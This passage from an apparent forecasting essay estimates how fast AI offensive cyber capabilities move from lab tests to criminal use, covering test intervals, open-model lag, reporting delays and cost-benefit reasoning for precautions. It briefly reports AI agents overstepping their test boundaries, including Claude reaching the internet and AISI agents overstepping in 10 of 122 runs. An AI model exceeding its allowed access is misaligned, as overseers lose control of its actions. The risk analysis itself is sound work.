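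Anthropic's rate isn't very good for tests either. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, so there were at most three independent accidents. The denominator counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. The numerator later rose to seven. In AISI's hacking challenge that month, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups set up their tests and what they counted.

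A deployment rate would need ordinary sessions as its denominator, and a search of those sessions that would have caught a break-in.

### How long it takes to get from one stage to the next

Deadlines depend on how quickly behaviours spread from laboratories to criminals. The lag between tests and real use combines several delays, and we can roughly estimate each one from the cases so far.

| Interval | Case | Length |
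| --- | --- | --- |
| One test to a harder one | AISI's "The Last Ones" in April 2026, Zero Energy on 1 December | 7 to 8 months |
| Risk rating of an unreleased model to its release | Astra, August to September 2026 | Under 2 months |
| Leading models to freely downloadable ones | AISI's hacking tests in 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Prototype to a real attack of a similar kind | PromptLock in August 2025, JadePuffer in June 2026 | 10 months |
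| Start of a rise in attacks to an official report of it | September to 24 November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Progress between AISI's two ranges was faster than the dates alone suggest, because the second range was better defended. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the weakly defended range in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, was completing the hardened range every time. AISI calls this a rapid advance.

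It would be wrong to treat the roughly five months between the April result and the rise in AI-assisted attacks as the time from test to use. There is no evidence that the attackers were using the capabilities Mythos Preview had demonstrated. According to Martin, they mostly combined hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI-assisted attacks had also reached real victims before the autumn, as JadePuffer shows.

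The delay in reporting can mislead close observers. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" to that September. A forecaster who had taken the lack of an observed rise as evidence that real use was still far off would have been wrong because reporting lagged by about two months.

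The gap between leading and downloadable models is the most useful interval for forecasting, because developers can't switch off a model that runs on a criminal's own machine. If the gap is 6 to 10 months, a downloadable model with hacking ability similar to that of GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September 2026, would appear between March and July 2027. AISI has since found a narrower gap, which suggests an earlier date, but it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

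All of these intervals are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only behaviours that have reached the later stage. It leaves out those that have stayed in the laboratory for years.

### If evidence from use comes too late

Someone who insists on seeing a dangerous capability in use may have to wait for a disaster. With a pathogen, for example, the first observed use could be an epidemic. If the forecast depends on official findings, the wait is months longer.

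That is a good argument against using one stage as the threshold for every decision. But the stage only describes the evidence. Whether to act on it also depends on the cost of acting and the size of the possible loss:

*a precaution is worth its cost if reduction in probability × loss > cost*

For a company facing a possible £50 million loss, a £100,000 precaution pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. A laboratory demonstration can easily justify believing that it will. A £10 million precaution would have to lower the probability by more than 20 percentage points, and few companies should believe that on the basis of one test.

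British officials already act this way. They responded to the Zero Energy result with the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), without waiting for a criminal to repeat the attack. Constantin reports that they advised organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI likewise used test evidence to set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher-risk.

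Conditional forecasts can estimate the benefit of a safeguard before any harm has occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, their estimate fell to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 expected lives a year, which is an argument for these safeguards based entirely on forecasts.

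The objection still has some force, because busy people will read "only demonstrated in a test" as permission to wait. Forecasters can make waiting harder by attaching a decision to the early question. For example, a hospital could decide now to disconnect its oldest equipment from the internet within 30 days if the test question resolves yes. Forecasters can then use the incident question to check whether the warning was right.

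### Slow organisations and quick attackers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, new drugs still need clinical trials, however fast AI finds them. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their own test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

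If they are right, a forecaster should estimate use from how organisations adopted earlier technologies and give less weight to the latest benchmark. The record is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. Customers were therefore paying for AI sooner than expected, although a company can buy many subscriptions without changing much about how it works.

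Their argument applies unevenly to crime. An extortion gang has no procurement process to slow adoption, and a single early adopter is enough to resolve the incident question. Slow adoption by most attackers would lower the forecast on the share question much more. The argument is also stronger for the very largest attacks, because GovAI found that attacks on the power grid were limited by the attackers' ability to run the operation.

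Organisations that adopt AI slowly are also easier to attack. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This fits with Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the five steps above, slow adoption might therefore make attackers less likely to try, but make any attempt more likely to become a nationally significant incident.
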